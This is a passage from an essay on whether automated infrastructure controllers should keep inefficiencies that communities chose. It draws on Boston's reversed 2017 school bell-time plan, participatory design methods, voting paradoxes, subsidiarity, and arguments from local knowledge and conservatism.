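Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot could use what it infers to tell a person about a conflict and ask what they want. A controller could likewise propose a change and ask the community about it before making it. The simplest way to ask is a survey, but a badly designed survey has the same problems as inferring preferences from behaviour.

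Suppose District B's residents must choose between 20 and 40 seconds, and they split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous either-or answers can't reveal why. Three very different districts would produce the same result:

| Situation in the district | Two different residents disagree | One resident, asked twice, gives different answers | Residents who choose "no preference" if the survey offers it |
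|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes from day to day | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody minds, but the survey demands an answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking some residents twice distinguishes a district split into firm camps from the other two cases, and offering a "no preference" option identifies the district where nobody minds. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on artificial data. Real residents may repeat their first answer from memory, which would make their views look firmer than they are.

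Economists often use choice experiments to measure how much people would give up for something, which a survey asking whether they like it does not reveal. They show each person several pairs of packages that differ in a few features and in price, then fit the noisy-choice model to the answers. Suppose a power company offers households pairs of heating plans, some of which let them override adjustments. In the fitted model, an override adds 0.6 to β × value, and each dollar of monthly discount adds 0.05, so the override is worth 0.6 / 0.05 = $12 a month. β multiplies both numbers and cancels out, so including a price solves the problem that could not be solved with the village's pump records.

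Real payments are a stricter test. In the San Mateo car-charging experiment by Burlig and colleagues, $40 a month raised enrolment from 1.0% to 4.6%. Taken at face value, the noisy-choice model implies that it would take about $118 a month to get half of all households to join. That greatly overstates how much households disliked losing control, because it also reflects unanswered emails.

The group invited only to share data gives a better comparison, since its members presumably ignored emails just as often. On the same model, the gap between that group's 2% enrolment and the 1% is worth about $18 a month, a rough estimate of how much these households valued keeping control. The estimate depends on very small percentages and assumes that a dollar has the same effect on everyone, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

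Hypothetical answers have further problems. A household that will never have to pay for an override can claim it would pay a lot, and one that hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate its discomfort. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and others in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values. An operator can reduce these problems by telling residents what each setting costs, varying the order of the questions, and giving the answers real consequences. If District B's residents know that the council will adopt the setting they choose and charge them part of the cost, they have more reason to answer carefully.

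### What an answer is worth

Asking takes time and money, and residents tire of questionnaires, so a controller shouldn't ask about everything. Decision theory gives a way to work out when it is worthwhile. Suppose that removing a local difference gains 100 if nobody chose it and loses 400 if the community did. If p is the probability that the community chose it, the expected result of removing it is:

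100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p = 100 − 500p

This is positive only when p is below 0.2. Above that, the controller should leave the difference alone, even if it is much more likely to be an accident than a choice.

If the controller asked and always received a correct answer, it would remove the difference only when nobody had chosen it, and its expected gain would be 100 × (1 − p). The value of asking is that gain minus the expected gain without asking.

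| Probability that it was chosen | Best result without asking | Result with a perfect answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At a probability of 0.1, the answer is worth 40 because it prevents a one-in-ten chance of losing 400. At 0.3, the controller would have left the difference alone, so the answer is worth 70 because it offers a 70% chance of gaining 100. Asking is worth most at 0.2, where the controller has no reason to favour either action. If a survey costs 30, it is worth running when the probability is between 0.075 and 0.7.

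Real answers are sometimes wrong. If a survey gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the truth is, its value falls from 40 to 14 at a probability of 0.1, and from 70 to 32 at 0.3. Below a certain accuracy, the survey has no value because the controller would do the same thing whatever residents said. At a probability of 0.3, that threshold is about 63%, and a rushed questionnaire that confuses firm preferences with indifference could well fall below it.

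Checking records first can make asking less urgent. In the earlier example of a city with 100 lasting differences, a written decision raised the probability that people chose a difference from 0.2 to 0.6, and the absence of one lowered it to 0.1. If the controller removes the 80 differences that have no written decision, it gains 7,200 from the 72 that nobody chose and loses 3,200 on the eight that people did, so the records are worth 4,000. Perfect answers about all 100 would then add another 4,000, mostly by preserving those eight.

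The results depend heavily on the loss of 400, which is an estimate of how much a community cares. If the loss were 100, the controller should remove anything with less than a 0.5 probability of having been chosen, and if it were 900, that threshold would fall to 0.1. A choice experiment in a few districts could provide a first estimate. If an operator guesses a low figure instead, it will seldom consult communities.

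## Taking part in setting the objective

Surveys usually ask residents about options somebody else has drawn up. Residents can also help decide what the software should aim for, how much each aim should count and what it must never do. Boston's public schools consulted thousands of people about such questions in 2016 and 2017. The timetable that followed served goals many of them had named, but protests stopped it in about two weeks.

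### Why Boston's buses depend on its school bells

Boston's 125 public schools start at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus can serve up to three of them each morning. Parents and staff most often prefer a start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), but giving every school that time would take far more buses. Under the existing times, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00.

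The district held a competition for better bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Their program, described in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, joins the stops into trips, and prepares several sets of trips for each school, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible. A school may end up with more trips than it needs, because short trips free the buses sooner for the next school.

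The program's plan used 530 buses, while the district's hand-made plan had used 650. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* gives the district's estimate as $3–5 million and notes that rising costs and enrolment make the savings hard to determine. Boston adopted these routes and kept them when it abandoned the new start times.

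Start times are a harder problem, because there are far too many possible timetables to work out bus routes for each one. The MIT team therefore gave every pair of schools a score for how easily a bus could finish at one and go on to the other, given when each starts. The program begins with some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. It minimises:

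total = Σ (weight of a goal × how badly the timetable serves that goal)

If start times had been chosen to save buses, 450 buses would have been enough. The district added other goals after its consultation. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, better times for schools with many special-education students, and any savings to go to classrooms. It wanted all of this done equitably. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between these goals.

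### Ten thousand people and a two-week reversal

The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that the consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. According to the district's slides for its governing committee, Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey, 1,660 people filled in an online form, and only a little over 300 came to the 17 events. The total in the slides is about 20,000, which apparently includes more than 10,000 website views.

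Few of these people could have known how the plan would affect their own mornings. Goodman found that the consultations had not made clear how start times would change, and that families could not try out the model themselves.

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on the new goals, and the district published a start time for every school. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the further savings at $12 million a year. But about 85% of schools would get a new start time, with a median change of one hour, and 17 elementary schools would move by two hours or more, some from 9:30 to 7:15.

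Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. At a committee meeting on 13 December, parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms". Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, argued that no school's schedule should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, first defended the policy and arranged ten more meetings. On 22 December he withdrew the timetable, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* also quotes the teachers' union, which welcomed the decision but said it would be hard news for schools that start at 9:30 and for families who had looked forward to later high school start times.

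### A timetable that favoured better-off families

The old start times were unequal. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78), and poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. White students were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, with 39% starting then. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00.

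According to Joi Ito in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, white families make up about 15% of the school system, but nearly all the parents in a photograph of the protest were white. Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's process. After the MIT researchers asked to meet him, he concluded that the new timetable was better on the whole and that most people would have agreed if they had understood its aims. A controller that preserves whatever people defend most loudly may preserve their advantage over their neighbours.

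That account leaves out some of the plan's opponents. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two other groups supported later high school starts but objected to the plan's effect on younger children. In a letter reported in *Read the letter from the NAACP condemning the new Boston Public School start times* (2017), they argued that parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Many could not collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55, or pay someone else to do it. One YMCA charged over $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 until 6:00. A timetable can therefore give every racial group the same share of good times and still cost poor families more. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* asked for an equity assessment that took this into account.

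In 1990 the district had put schools into three tiers of start times and promised to rotate the tiers every five years, so that each school would have each start time for five years in every fifteen. Nobody enforced the rotation, and most schools kept the times they were first given, so the lasting pattern contradicted the only recorded decision. Families could not have known what the old timetable cost, because the district itself couldn't calculate that until the MIT team built its model. At Boston Renaissance, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named 7:30 as their favourite time. For the rest, the old timetable was closer to an imposed difference than a chosen one.

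Other families had more of a choice. Boston lets parents apply to different schools, and a considerable minority of those surveyed liked a 9:30 start. Many protesters may also have cared less about the old times than about keeping the childcare and working hours they had arranged around them. The city's decision to keep the old timetable in December 2017 looks more like a chosen inefficiency, because the city knew what it was giving up and had an alternative. But the people who pressed for that decision were mostly those the change would have hurt, and the children who had been getting out of school at 4:10 still did.

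### What participants can change

The software could have accounted for the parents' dislike of sudden change. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change among the optional goals in their technical appendix, and they let the district choose how the penalty grows. If it grows in proportion to the minutes moved, shifting one school by two hours counts the same as shifting four schools by half an hour each. If it grows with the square of the minutes, the two-hour shift counts four times as much (14,400 against 3,600). The squared penalty is closer to the parents' objection, and a new run took about half an hour.

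Participation can affect a controller at four points, and the last of them leaves its decisions as they were:

| What participants change | An example from Boston |
|---|---|
| The objective | Adding a penalty for moving a school far from its present time |
| The weights | Deciding how many extra buses an earlier finish for young children is worth |
| The constraints | Forbidding any school to move by more than an hour in a year |
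| The announcement | Explaining the finished timetable more clearly |

Boston's families influenced the goals, but the district decided how much weight to give each one and picked the final timetable. After the timetable was published, the district's website suggested after-school programmes, explanatory letters to employers, or a transfer to another school. WBUR (2017) noted that the website did not list recalculating a single school's start time as an option.

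Critics and researchers agree that people should set the goals. Sébastien Martin, one of the MIT researchers, told MuckRock that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" and only narrows the options to good ones. They disagree about what went wrong. Ito thinks that parents did not see the trade-offs. Goodman suspects that too many families would have found the change unacceptable however anyone explained it. The civil rights groups' letter supports her view, because the groups understood and shared the aim of later high school starts but objected to the consequences for everyone else.

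Explaining the weights better would still have helped, because they mean little to people who can't see their effects. A mother can say in a survey that teenagers' sleep is very important without realising that prioritising it might mean a 7:15 school start for her six-year-old.

### San Francisco's second attempt

Two of the Boston researchers later tried a different approach in San Francisco, where a new state law required later starts for older students. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes a tool that lets officials explore timetables themselves. The tool estimates bus costs more roughly, so it can produce a timetable in tens of seconds. Officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet, saw which options remained, and changed their minds as they went. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the researchers aimed for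 timetables that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget.

San Francisco changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year. In a survey the next year, a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved. In the student project *Surprise?*, Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, but those who got their second choice averaged 2.73, which is below neutral.

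The tool does not fully explain the result. The law required the district to act, and families had to rebuild their routines anyway because pupils had been learning from home during the pandemic. The people using the spreadsheet were officials, so the result is evidence for letting decision-makers explore options, but weaker evidence about residents.

Researchers have since extended the idea to school attendance maps, which assign homes to schools. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes a process in which residents and officials state the constraints they want, often discover that no map can satisfy them all, and work out which ones to relax. A newer version, presented at Georgia Tech, adds large language models to address the problem that planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map. San Francisco's survey provides only indirect evidence on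 whether residents accept a map more readily after helping to adjust it.

### Random samples and models that vote

Ito suggests that Boston could have used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents spends several days learning about a policy and debating its goals. A random sample of 200 school families would have included about 30 white families, correcting the imbalance in the photograph. But it would have included only about 27 families from the 17 elementary schools facing the largest changes, if those schools were of average size. The other 173 families could have listened to them carefully and still outvoted them.

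In another method, people build the decision rule itself. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Somebody must decide which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest saves driving, but a more distant one may serve people in greater need.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of how they would allocate donations. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three possible recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. The program recommends the recipients with the most points to a human dispatcher, with an explanation.

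In a test on past donations, the combined program distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and thought it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. The test used historical data and only about two dozen people, and Lee and colleagues warn that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

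| Method | Who takes part | What they produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Whoever responds | Opinions for officials to interpret | Officials can misread or ignore them |
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample | A considered view of the trade-offs | Those hit hardest may be few in the sample |
| Stakeholder-built models | Invited members of each group | A rule that ranks options every time | The tool may shape the views it records |

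Voting models suit a food charity better than a school timetable. The charity makes many small decisions, so a recipient that loses one may win the next, whereas a school has one start time and may keep it for decades. A traffic signal is more like the school. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of vote for AI systems assembled from parts that different groups contribute, but its test systems were built and run centrally, so they don't show how shared control would work.

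### When the answer depends on the procedure

Even if everybody takes part and answers honestly, the community's answer can depend on how somebody adds up the votes. Suppose nine residents of District B rank three crossing times:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |

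If the option with the most first choices wins, the answer is 20 seconds. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, 40 seconds wins by five to four. Under the Borda rule, 30 seconds wins with 11 points, and the others get 8 each. The argument for 30 seconds is good because it would also beat either alternative in a direct vote, but an official who preferred 20 or 40 could get that result by choosing a respectable procedure.

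A different problem arises when people vote on reasons as well as results. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
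|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three workers reason consistently and reject the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each reason for it. If the group votes on the reasons and acts on the result, it buys a guard that no member wanted to pay for. The group can avoid this by voting on the sacrifice itself, but then it can't explain its decision by its majority views on the reasons.

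List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give everyone an equal say, treat every question alike and always produce consistent group views. A cleverer voting rule therefore won't remove the difficulty, and a group has to give up at least one of these conditions. Groups often give up treating every question alike, and let the votes on some questions override the votes on others.

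The conflict disappears if people's disagreements have a simple enough structure. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent if people can be placed in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The three workers can't be lined up this way, because each is alone in rejecting one of the reasons and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Discussion might help a community by leading its members to see a dispute as one main trade-off, such as traffic against crossing time, though it could also reveal new reasons to disagree.

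Boston's consultation worked somewhat like a vote on the reasons for a timetable. It found support for later start times for high schools, earlier ones for elementary schools and reinvesting the savings, and the software derived a timetable from these aims. Protesters objected to the finished timetable, but nobody polled all families on it, so a majority may have favoured it.

Whether people vote on reasons or results also affects what a controller stores. A vote for a result, such as 40 seconds, gives it a constraint, while votes on reasons give it goals and weights, from which it may compute a setting that nobody wants. An operator that collects reasons should therefore show people the resulting setting before using it.

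### People who are outvoted and people who never attend

Boston's survey found that parents disagreed even within a single school. At one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, each start time on offer had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. Whichever time the school gets, some families will lose, and they won't have chosen it even if it is called the community's choice. Valencia's organic growers were in the same position when their neighbours voted to put fertiliser in the water.

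Some designs soften this without giving a minority a veto. A constraint can limit how much anyone loses, as Wu's one-hour limit would have done. An exception can help where technology allows it, as with Valencia's separate pipes, but two children at the same school can't have different bell times. Rotation shares the loss over time. Boston's 1990 policy promised rotation, but each change would have disrupted every family's routine, which may be partly why nobody enforced it.

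People who never answer are harder to protect because the data contain so little about them. Fewer parents responded to Boston's survey at schools with more disadvantaged students. To stop a handful of answers from deciding a school's score, analysts added three imaginary parents to each school, with the average preferences of all parents in the survey. These imaginary parents made up 4% of the parents counted where 76 real parents had answered, but half where only three had. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it pulls schools with the fewest responses most strongly toward the average, so their parents' unusual preferences are the most likely to be hidden.

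San Francisco had a similar gap, with response rates ranging from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Patel reweighted the answers to match the make-up of the district, and average satisfaction rose by at most 0.04 points. This suggests that uneven response did little to distort the average, provided that parents who didn't answer felt much like those of the same background who did. But a night-shift worker with no time for a questionnaire may also have the most trouble with a new timetable.

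Organisations can represent some of the residents who are absent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a system that a city uses to carry out its policies, brought together municipal staff, the city's ombudsman and civil society groups. The researchers chose these groups for their expertise and first introduced them to the system and the public register that describes it. Such people can ask better questions than most residents have time to prepare. But they also claim to speak for others, and a city should check that claim, for instance by asking a random sample of the residents concerned.

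### Taking part after the decision

Roy Karp, a Boston parent, told WBUR that the district often announces a major change and then reacts to unhappy families, and he called the timetable a "fait accompli". Many critics of participation similarly complain that officials hold meetings so they can later say they consulted people, and that the meetings lend authority to a decision that was never open to change. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results causes participation fatigue, which leaves the next meeting to the people with the most time or anger.

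Boston's case is more mixed than Karp's description suggests. The early consultation influenced the goals, and the ten December meetings came just before a complete reversal. But families could only accept the whole plan or try to stop all of it, and stopping it meant that nobody got the improvements.

An operator can avoid that by publishing a draft with each school's or district's result before the vote, and by saying in advance which goals, weights and constraints are still open. People then need a way to test changes. Ito describes a simulation, later published by the Boston Globe, that let readers adjust cost, parents' preferences and student health and see the effects. It would have been more useful before the decision. Goodman proposes a similar tool for appeals, which would show an unhappy family how changing its school's start time would affect everyone else.

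Appeals may favour the most vocal and best-connected schools. Bertsimas and colleagues at MIT noticed this risk in the old system, in which the district adjusted one school at a time. For the same reason, a principal in the 2017 consultation asked the district not to give certain schools preference. Publishing every appeal and the burden it would place on other schools would make favours easier to spot. Turning successful appeals into general rules where possible would also help. If one school shows that a two-hour shift is intolerable, the district can limit the shift for all 125, including those whose parents never came to a meeting.

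## Is there a duty to preserve a chosen inefficiency?

Knowing that a community chose an inefficiency does not settle whether anyone has a duty to preserve it. District B's long red light causes 100 minutes of driver delay every hour whether or not residents voted for it, and the operator could reduce that delay with a few keystrokes. Any duty to leave the light alone would fall on the people who run the controller and write its objective.

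At least four arguments could support such a duty, based on welfare, self-government, local knowledge and the value of things that already exist. They justify preserving different practices, and some would also justify preserving practices that should be abandoned.

### Giving each place what it wants

The welfare argument is closest to the way a controller already works:

1. Infrastructure exists to make people better off.
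2. How well off it makes them depends partly on what they want.
3. Communities want different things.
4. Settings that follow each community's wishes therefore do more good than one setting for everybody.

The economist Wallace Oates stated the last step precisely in his 1972 decentralization theorem. *Optimal fiscal federalism* explains that a central government provides the same level of a public good everywhere, so local provision is preferable as long as its effects don't spill over into other places. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, attribute the gain to tailoring public goods to smaller groups whose members want similar things.

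The loss from uniformity is easy to calculate if the benefit of one more second of crossing time falls steadily as the crossing gets longer. Write q\* for the time a district likes best and b for how fast the benefit falls. At q\*, another second is worth nothing. Ten seconds short of it, another second is worth 10b. Adding up what the district misses between the actual time q and q\* gives the area of a triangle:

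loss = ½ × b × (q − q\*)²

With b = 2, three districts that prefer 20, 30 and 40 seconds would lose the following:

| Setting | District that prefers 20 | District that prefers 30 | District that prefers 40 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each district's own choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 seconds everywhere | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 seconds everywhere | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Thirty seconds is the best single setting, but it still leaves two of the three districts worse off. The formula squares the departure from a district's preferred time, so a district five seconds away loses 25 and one 20 seconds away loses 400. An operator with limited time should therefore focus on large departures and ignore rounding.

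The same formula applies to the earlier calculation that credited District B with 10 vehicle-seconds for every second of crossing time. In that calculation, b is ¼, so cutting the red light from 40 seconds to 20 causes a net loss of 50 vehicle-seconds per cycle.

Software weakens Oates's assumption that central control must be uniform, because a single controller can store a different crossing time for every junction. The operator still does not know q\*. The theorem gives a central operator a good reason to preserve differences, but it supports local control only to the extent that districts know their own preferences better than the operator can learn them.

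### When local wishes mislead or cost too much

People's wishes can be a poor guide to their welfare, because people may misjudge a drawback or stop wanting something because they can't have it. Philosophers call the second case an adaptive preference, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, residents of a hillside district with two hours of water a day may say they manage perfectly well.

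An inefficiency counts as chosen only if residents know what they are giving up and have a real alternative. This excludes the clearest cases of adaptive preference, where people prefer what they have because they have adjusted to having few options. It doesn't exclude people who have never tried the alternative available to them, and a trial month would help in those cases. But calling a preference adaptive is also a convenient way to overrule poor people, so an operator who does it should have some evidence besides the preference itself.

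Exceptions also cost money to maintain. If checking District B's special timing every year costs the equivalent of 30 points, the exception is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss. With b = 2, that means a departure of more than about five and a half seconds. The threshold is low when the exception is a number in a signal's software and much higher when it is a second set of pipes, like those some of Valencia's organic growers had to pay for.

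Spillovers are a more serious objection, because the drivers whom District B delays mostly live elsewhere. Suppose each extra second of red leaves them 8 points worse off. Another second is worth 2 × (40 − q) to residents, which equals 8 when q is 36, so 36 seconds is best for everyone together. If District B decides alone, it sets 40 seconds, which is four too many and 16 points worse overall than the best setting. If the city imposes 30, the red is six seconds too short and the loss is 36 points.

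If outsiders lose 10 points a second, the best setting is 35 seconds, and the uniform 30 and the district's own choice miss it by the same amount. If outsiders lose more than that, the uniform 30 does better than leaving the choice to the district. They would have to lose 40 points a second before 20 became the right setting, so a modest spillover is a reason to shorten District B's red light while still giving weight to what its residents want.

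Some goods are poorly suited to local choice because they are meant to protect the poorest people. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* gives the central government an important role in poor relief, since payments to the poor can shrink when localities set them. A city could reasonably treat a basic supply of drinking water the same way. *Tobin Meets Oates* examines a system in which the central government guarantees everyone a minimum amount of a good and local governments can add to it from their own resources. When people care that everyone gets enough of the good, this system was more efficient than every other system compared, for a relevant range of such preferences.

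A traffic controller can copy that design by setting a safe crossing time as the minimum everywhere and adding District B's extra 20 seconds to it. The analogy is imperfect, because drivers from elsewhere do most of the extra waiting.

### The right to decide badly

The welfare argument fails if District B is simply wrong. Its residents might feel no more hurried with 20 seconds than with 40, in which case the extra delay buys nothing. An argument from self-government would still protect their decision:

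1. A community is entitled to decide matters that mainly concern its own members.
2. This entitlement doesn't depend on deciding well.
3. The crossing is such a matter, and residents decided it fairly.
4. Outsiders therefore may not reverse the decision just because they would get better results.

A community that chooses to keep an inefficiency is like a patient who refuses treatment that would help. The doctor may argue but not operate. A community is different because its majority also decides for people who voted the other way. Every vote does this, so it is more a reason to limit self-government than to reject it. A community's decision has a weaker claim to be respected if it takes away something its minority is entitled to, or if the losers have no way to reopen the question.

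It is harder to show that the crossing mainly concerns District B, because the wider public pays for the signal network, drives on the road and elects the council that runs both. The wider public can also claim a right to govern itself, and it outnumbers the district's residents.

Subsidiarity is the best-known principle for dividing decisions between larger and smaller groups. Pope Pius XI stated it in 1931, writing that a larger association does wrong when it takes over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The Treaty on European Union made it a two-part legal test. Where the EU shares a power with its member states, it may act only if the states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the proposed action's scale or effects.

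For traffic signals, the test separates two decisions that controllers usually make together. A group of cars can move smoothly through neighbouring signals only if the signals' cycles are coordinated, which no single district can arrange. But a district can decide how to divide one junction's 90-second cycle between pedestrians and cars. The city would then set the cycle, the safe minimum and perhaps a limit on how much traffic a district may hold back, and District B would choose within those bounds.

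The result of a subsidiarity test depends on which aim it uses. If the aim is to reduce delay, a city will nearly always do better than a district. The street closures in Leonia, New Jersey, failed a test of that kind. Subsidiarity protects local choices only if whoever applies it takes the local aim into account.

Even so, the wider public may sometimes overrule District B, but under the self-government argument, someone with authority must actually decide to do so. Suppose voters back a plan to cut the city's average delay by 10%. They have not decided anything about District B, since hardly any of them had its crossing in mind. If a controller then halves the district's crossing time to help meet the target, no public body has considered the residents' wish and rejected it.

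If the council debates the crossing and votes for 20 seconds, residents can still say the council was wrong, but not that a program overruled them by accident. Councillors can't debate thousands of timings, but they shouldn't need to, because communities will have deliberately chosen only a small share of them.

### What people on the spot know

An operator who doubts that residents have any right to a slow crossing may still have a reason to leave it alone, because the residents may know something the operator doesn't:

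1. People who live with a system learn things about it that its measurements miss.
2. Lasting local practices contain some of that knowledge, even if nobody can explain it.
3. Removing a practice can destroy the knowledge for good.
4. An operator should therefore not remove a practice without understanding it.

The political scientist James Scott collected examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted timber they could count and predict, so they and their successors replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of trees, often Norway spruce. The first planting did well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. Later plantings did worse, and Scott cites losses of 20–30% over two or three generations of trees.

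The foresters had measured timber but left out the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile, and the villagers, who used the old forest for grazing, firewood and medicine. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that comes from long experience of one place and is hard to write down. An example is a gatekeeper's ability to tell from the colour of the water that a canal bank is about to give way.

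Scott's examples are mostly disasters, so they can't show how often planners fail. He also accepted that the maps and registers states use to simplify society make both social welfare and oppression possible. And a lasting practice may preserve a mistake as reliably as knowledge. Still, planners in Bali had much the same experience as the foresters, which suggests that the problem extends beyond forestry.

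G. K. Chesterton's fence is the popular form of this argument. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces the short version, that nobody should take a fence down without knowing why someone put it up, to a notebook that John F. Kennedy kept in 1945. In Chesterton's own version, from 1929, a reformer finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses and sends him off to think. Once he can explain what the fence is for, he may get permission to destroy it.

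Chesterton argues that fences don't grow by themselves, so somebody had a reason for thinking the fence would be good for somebody (reprinted in full in Muehlenberg, 2022, *On Chesterton's Fence*). Anyone who learns the reason may conclude that it was always bad, has become bad or no longer applies. Chesterton's argument requires only that there was a reason, though Muehlenberg goes further and says that long-standing institutions have arisen for good reason.

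Some infrastructure settings were never chosen for the place where they are used. A traffic signal, for example, can run for years on the timings its manufacturer supplied. Other settings may have benefited some people at their neighbours' expense. A strict rule against removing anything unexplained would protect a setting forever if the engineer who entered it had died without leaving notes. When a setting's history is lost, it makes sense to look for its present use, for instance by asking who would miss it.

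In an older Chesterton story, from 1905, a crowd pulls down a lamp-post. Some people want electric light, some want the old iron and some want darkness. They quickly succeed, then fight in the dark over what should come next. Opponents of District B's red light could be just as divided. Commuters may want a faster drive, parents may want a footbridge, and a developer may want the market's land. An operator who counts them as one majority for removing the light will learn only afterwards that they wanted incompatible things.

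### Waiting when a change can't be undone

The case for leaving a practice alone is strongest when removing it can't be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later.

Imagine a village that shares out its canal water at monthly meetings, and a controller that could do the job without them. Ending the meetings would save time worth 10 a year. But there is a 20% chance that the meetings do something the village needs or wants, such as settling quarrels early, and ending them would then cost it 30 a year overall. A year of inquiry, or a year without meetings, would reveal the truth. Over ten years, the results are:

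| Decision | Meetings turn out not to matter (80%) | Meetings turn out to matter (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never end them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End them now for good | +100 | −300 | 20 |
| Inquire for a year, then decide | +90 | 0 | 72 |
| End them now and restart them after a year if they mattered | +100 | −30 | 74 |

If the village can't restart its meetings, an inquiry first is much better than ending them now. If it can restart them easily, a trial is slightly better than an inquiry. Keeping the meetings forever without finding out what they do is the worst of the four options.

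The local-knowledge argument therefore supports delay and inquiry, but not permanent preservation. It also gives little reason to protect the timing of District B's signal, because a technician can restore the 40 seconds from a saved file. But if customers stop coming to the market beside the crossing during a trial of the shorter red light, some stallholders may give up their pitches, and restoring the old timing won't necessarily bring them back.

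The argument also no longer applies once careful measurement has shown what a practice does. If the practice has no hidden function, the only remaining reason to preserve it is that residents want it.

### Valuing what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a Marxist for much of his career, proposed a different reason to keep things. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

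1. Some existing things are valuable.
2. People should value those particular things, and not only the amount of value they contain.
3. Someone who would replace a valuable thing whenever a slightly better one became available treats it as a mere container.
4. There is therefore some reason to keep it, even at a cost.

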